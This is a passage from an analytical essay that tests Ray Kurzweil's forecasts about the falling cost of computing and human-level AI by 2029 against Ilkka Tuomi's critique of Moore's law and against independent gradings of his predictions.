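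Tuomi attributes the industry's success mainly to demand. In the late 1960s, manufacturers could already make chips more complex than they knew how to use. Tuomi lists the products that gave these chips a use: digital clocks and calculators, then minicomputers and mainframes, then the IBM PC with Microsoft's software in the 1980s, and finally the internet in the 1990s. People other than the chip makers invented most of these uses. For long periods, demand was so abundant that chip makers could act as if it were unlimited.

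By Moore's account, customers in 1984 wanted about a third of what they had forecast. Prices collapsed, and Intel cut a third of its workforce and gave up making its main type of memory chip. Tuomi also found that the speed ratings of Intel's processors did not rise for about three and a half years after 1982.

Kurzweil answered that new markets are part of the process. Cheaper chips make new products affordable, and their sales pay for the next generation of chips. This is plausible, and the recovery after 1985 fits it, but it assumes that a new use always turns up in time. Tuomi's history contains about four such cases, too few to establish a law. A three-year delay is also longer than one of Kurzweil's doubling times.

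### Clock speed and the trend since 2004

Kurzweil derived yearly doubling by multiplying transistor counts by clock speed, which he assumed doubled every two years. Clock speed had seldom grown that fast. In the data Tuomi used for desktop computers sold in the United States, it grew about fourfold in the first decade, doubling every five years, and somewhat less than tenfold between 1986 and 1995. It began to grow rapidly only from about 1994.

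Tuomi wrongly concluded from these numbers that clock speed had grown too slowly to produce the 18-month figure when combined with transistor counts. If transistor counts double every 24 months, clock speed needs to double only every six years for the combined doubling time to be 18 months, and it was growing faster than that.

Tuomi's better objection is that multiplying transistor count by clock speed does not measure performance. If transistor counts double every two years and clock speed quadruples in a decade, the product rises 128-fold. Intel's own ratings, in millions of instructions per second, rose only about tenfold in the first decade. The ratings understate the gain because later processors handled more data with each instruction, but the gap is wide enough to make Kurzweil's multiplication doubtful even for the period before clock speeds stalled.

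Clock speeds stalled in 2004. Faster switching produces more heat, and manufacturers could no longer remove it cheaply. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil took his clock-speed trend from a 2002 industry roadmap with projections to 2016. Muehlhauser and Rieber report that actual speeds fell far short of that trend. Doubling every year from 2004 to 2016 would have produced a 4,096-fold gain, and doubling every two years would have produced a 64-fold gain.

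Manufacturers used their extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores raise performance only when programmers can divide the work among them. The economist Kenneth Flamm analyzed software benchmarks and found that processor performance improved much more slowly after 2000 than in the late 1990s. The stall removed Kurzweil's route to a 12-month doubling, but computing per dollar, the trend he cared about most, kept growing exponentially up to 2014, by Muehlhauser and Rieber's estimate.

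Growth in memory chip capacity also slowed. The capacity of the main type of memory chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, which is the 18-month doubling that Tuomi called a myth. It doubled every two years from 1998, and only once between 2006 and 2010. The price of hard-disk storage fell exponentially for about 30 years until October 2011, when floods in Thailand damaged factories. Prices rose for a time and had fallen little by 2014.

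The growth in transistor counts has held up better than any of these. The 2024 review *Neuromorphic engineering* compares the 2,300 transistors of the first microprocessors with 200 billion in a modern graphics processor, a gain of almost 90 million times in about 53 years, or a doubling every 24 months. The old problem of definition has returned, though, because Nvidia's Blackwell processor reaches 208 billion by joining two pieces of silicon in one package. Part of the gain therefore comes from using more silicon instead of packing transistors more densely.

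Cost per transistor is more relevant to Kurzweil's argument, but harder to measure. In *Understanding Moore's Law*, Moore divided the industry's yearly revenue by the number of transistors it made and got about one ten-millionth of a dollar each. This average mixes cheap memory with more expensive processors, so it can fall just because the industry sells more memory. The slower decline that Bajikar describes agrees with Coyle and Hampton's finding that computing costs have fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

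## How Kurzweil's dated forecasts turned out

Kurzweil tied many dates to his curve, and enough of them have passed to test it. The forecast closest to Tuomi's objections concerns hardware alone. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain "around the year 2023" and that one cent would buy it in 2037. He expected the capacity of the whole human race to cost $1,000 in 2049 and one cent in 2059. The copy of the essay on his website carries a later date, but the blog post *Ray Kurzweil*, on A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way, quoted the same four years in April 2004, so he did not change them after that.

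### A human brain for $1,000

Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs 20,000 trillion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second. The fastest consumer graphics card of 2023 was Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, which came out in October 2022 at $1,599. That is a little under $1,000 in 2001 dollars, so Kurzweil's sum would buy about one card. Nvidia rates the card at 82.6 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits.

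The card therefore falls short of the forecast by a factor of about 240, or nearly eight doublings. Without the inflation adjustment, $1,000 bought about 52 trillion operations per second, and the shortfall is a factor of about 390, or 8.6 doublings. Both factors slightly understate the shortfall because they use peak speed and leave out the cost of the rest of the computer.

The card also has circuits that run neural networks on 8-bit numbers, which have only 256 possible values. These circuits perform about 660 trillion operations per second, which narrows the gap to a factor of 30, or about five doublings. Kurzweil would have some justification for counting these operations, because he said that his figures from 2000 onward assumed simplified neural calculations that need at least 100 times less computation than ordinary ones. But his published formula reaches 2 × 10^16 in late 2023 without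 any such reduction. With a hundredfold reduction, it reaches that figure in 2017, so counting the simplified calculations also makes the forecast due earlier. Tuomi argued that computing power has no single measure, and the choice of measure here changes the size of the miss by a factor of eight, but the forecast fails on both measures.

Kurzweil's curve was wrong about the speed of a $1,000 computer in 2023, regardless of the brain's capacity. His forecast that such a computer would match a brain could still be correct if the brain's capacity is lower than he estimated, and he did call his estimate conservatively high.

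The hardware forecasts for 2009 came closer. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, as excerpted on the blog Rad Geek People's Daily, Kurzweil expected a $1,000 personal computer to perform about a trillion calculations per second and supercomputers to match the brain. By 2009, graphics cards rated above a trillion operations per second sold for a few hundred dollars, so the first forecast was right if peak speed on a graphics card counts. The fastest supercomputer at the end of that year sustained less than a tenth of the speed Kurzweil estimated for the brain, and none sustained the full speed until 2013. For $1,000 machines, the forecast was about right after ten years and 240 times too high after more than twenty. The error would grow this way if the forecast growth rate kept rising while the actual rate did not.

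### What the doubling time does to a date

In 2000 Kurzweil estimated that if the brain turned out to be a million times more powerful than he supposed, his forecast date would slip by only seventeen years. That is correct if computing power doubles every ten months, but at slower rates the delay is much longer.

| Doubling time | Years for a 240-fold gain | Years for a millionfold gain | Years for a ten-billionfold gain |
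|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 20 | 33 |
| 19 months | 13 | 32 | 53 |
| 3 years | 24 | 60 | 100 |

Nordhaus found an average doubling time of 19 months for 1940 to 2001, and Kurzweil's own figure for the early twentieth century is three years. Kurzweil allowed 26 years for the ten-billionfold gain from the computing capacity of one brain to that of the whole human race.

Kurzweil's four dates depend on the acceleration that Tuomi disputed. Each milestone requires a hundred-thousandfold improvement on the one before, and he allowed 14 years for the first step, 12 for the next and 10 for the last. The doubling time would have to shrink from about ten months to about seven. If computing power per dollar instead doubled every 19 months from the 2022 graphics card onward, $1,000 would buy one brain's capacity in about 2035 and the human race's in the late 2080s, almost forty years later than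 he forecast.

### How graders have scored the forecasts

Most of Kurzweil's forecasts concern products, work and daily life, and graders disagree widely about them. Kurzweil's own grades are the most favorable. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 forecasts for 2009 in his 1999 book and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He rated forecasts "essentially correct" if he thought they were only a few years from coming true, which he considered fair because the book had dated its forecasts by decade, not by year.

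Stuart Armstrong, who researches AI forecasting, distrusted the existing ratings and recruited independent graders. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), volunteers rated 172 statements from the same book on a scale of true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. Nine people volunteered directly, though only one of them rated every statement. A second group came through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earn points. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019.

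In 2022, a much stricter grader went through Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's forecasts and counted 4 as correct out of the 59 that seemed clear enough to score. The list covered several target years, mainly 2009 and 2019.

| Grader | Forecasts | Right or mostly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
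| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |
| Strict grader, 2022 | 59, various years | 7% | not used | 93% |

Much of the disagreement comes from vague wording. Kurzweil had written that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He also marked correct a forecast that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", citing image sensors and some other specialized parts, though he conceded that this was not yet common in all chips. A reader who took "commonly" to mean "in most cases" would have marked both forecasts wrong.

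Graders also divide the text differently. Kurzweil has elsewhere claimed 102 correct out of 108, so the same book has been counted as containing 108, 147 and 172 forecasts. In one sentence, he predicts that intelligent roads will be in use for long-distance travel, and in the next he adds that local roads will still be mostly conventional. A volunteer in the 2013 exercise marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil was half right. A grader who treated the two as one forecast and required every part to be true would mark the whole forecast false. The strict grader of 2022 applied that rule to a forecast of personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and rejected it because only the book-sized ones had arrived. That grader also judged Wikipedia's summaries instead of Kurzweil's own sentences, so the 7 percent score only indirectly measures the accuracy of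 what he wrote.

The forecasts are also not independent of one another. In 2020 every volunteer who rated them marked the same five statements false, and all five concerned virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images and a convincing artificial sense of touch. Kurzweil's mistake about one technology therefore counted as five wrong forecasts. Similarly, a forecaster could gain several points for predicting faster chips by making separate forecasts for laptops, phones and supercomputers.

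The volunteers' scores are the best of these, because they cover the whole set of forecasts and the graders had no stake in the outcome. They are still rough, because the volunteers were self-selected and nobody knows how many of the forecasts a well-informed person in 1999 would have got right. The 2020 group gave its highest accuracy rating to the statement that the human underclass would still be an issue, which could have been predicted without any theory of technology. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was well above chance, since many of the forecasts were quite specific, and called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) still gives Kurzweil's own figure of 86 percent and mentions only in parentheses that some independent estimates are much lower.

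Kurzweil's defenders sometimes say that he gets the events right and the dates wrong. If everything arrives ten years late, most of his forecasts for 2019 should be true by 2029. An overestimated growth rate would instead produce delays that increase with the length of the forecast. If everything took twice as long as he expected, for example, most of the forecasts for 2019 should come true around 2039. The fall in accuracy from 42 percent for ten-year forecasts to 24 percent for twenty-year ones is consistent with both patterns.

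Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that perhaps his most important predictions were implicit in his exponential graphs, and that computing per dollar had followed a "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential" path for 110 years. By that standard, the hundredfold shortfall in 2023 matters more than the tally of individual predictions, including the disputed ones about jewelry.

### Capacity and use

Tuomi argued that the power of chips does not determine what people do with them. Kurzweil's misses only partly support this argument, because many of them were failures of the technology itself. He expected carbon nanotube circuits to be in general use and spinning disks to have disappeared by 2019, but manufacturers still build processors from silicon and sell hard disks. Nobody had built a convincing artificial sense of touch for the whole body by then either, so its absence is not evidence about demand.

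Remote work and teaching are better evidence for Tuomi. Kurzweil expected most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, to be remote by 2019. Video calls had been cheap for years by then, but people still mostly met in person. The pandemic made both forecasts true for a time in 2020, with essentially the same computers and networks as the year before.

Kurzweil's successful forecasts raise difficulties for both him and Tuomi. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that speech recognition, automatic captions and usable machine translation had arrived by about 2019, and judged Kurzweil's software forecasts much better than those about hardware and biology. In the commenter's view, nobody in 1999 could have predicted these advances just by extrapolating from the performance of existing translation and speech programs. Kurzweil therefore did better on software, where he had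 no smooth curve to extend, than on the price of computing, which he forecast badly despite having a century of data. The difficulty for Tuomi is that cheaper computing helped make these uses possible, even if it did not determine when people would adopt them.

### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is still open. He has repeatedly given 2029 as the date by which machines will, in the words quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, "do everything that any human being can do". His 2001 essay set a similarly broad standard for human-level intelligence, including artistic ability, creativity, "physically moving through the world" and responding appropriately to emotion.

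Kurzweil also has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on a narrower version of the forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. A machine could pass without being able to do physical tasks such as cooking, so Kurzweil could win the bet even if the broader forecast failed. If he graded his 2029 forecast as he graded those for 2009, he might also call it "essentially correct" even if the machine arrived in 2032.

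As of December 2026, Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 looks much less eccentric than it did in 1999. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared what forecasters had expected of AI with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, as did Todd, whose March 2025 article had argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Eighteen months of progress can't show whether a thirty-year forecast will be right, but it leaves little reason to dismiss 2029 as absurdly early.

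Kurzweil also partly anticipated how AI would develop. He wrote in 2001 that computers would be able to read and model text by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature. Companies now train language models on enormous collections of text, which is much closer to that idea than to his main expectation, that AI would come from brain scans. Today's systems did not come from brain scans.

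Human-level AI by 2029 would vindicate Kurzweil's date, but it would not show that the doubling time of computing had been shrinking, which is the claim Tuomi attacked. Todd attributes recent progress to training on large amounts of data, further training by trial and error, letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and software that lets it act as an agent. All four use a great deal of computing, but a developer can get more computing by spending more, even if the price of each calculation falls no faster than before.

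Kurzweil's hardware schedule is out of reach. He expected $1,000 of computing to match about a thousand human brains by 2030. Reaching that from the 2022 graphics card would require computing per dollar to double roughly every five months. If human-level AI arrived with hardware so far behind his schedule, the most likely explanations would be that he had overestimated how much computing a brain requires, or that heavy spending and better methods had made up the difference.

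If Kurzweil's 2029 forecast fails, that would not prove Tuomi right about the curves. The forecast could fail because the software isn't ready, even if the price of computing has fallen exactly as Kurzweil predicted. The feedback Kurzweil described might also appear late, if AI systems begin to speed up chip design. A sustained rise in the rate at which computing gets cheaper would be evidence of that.
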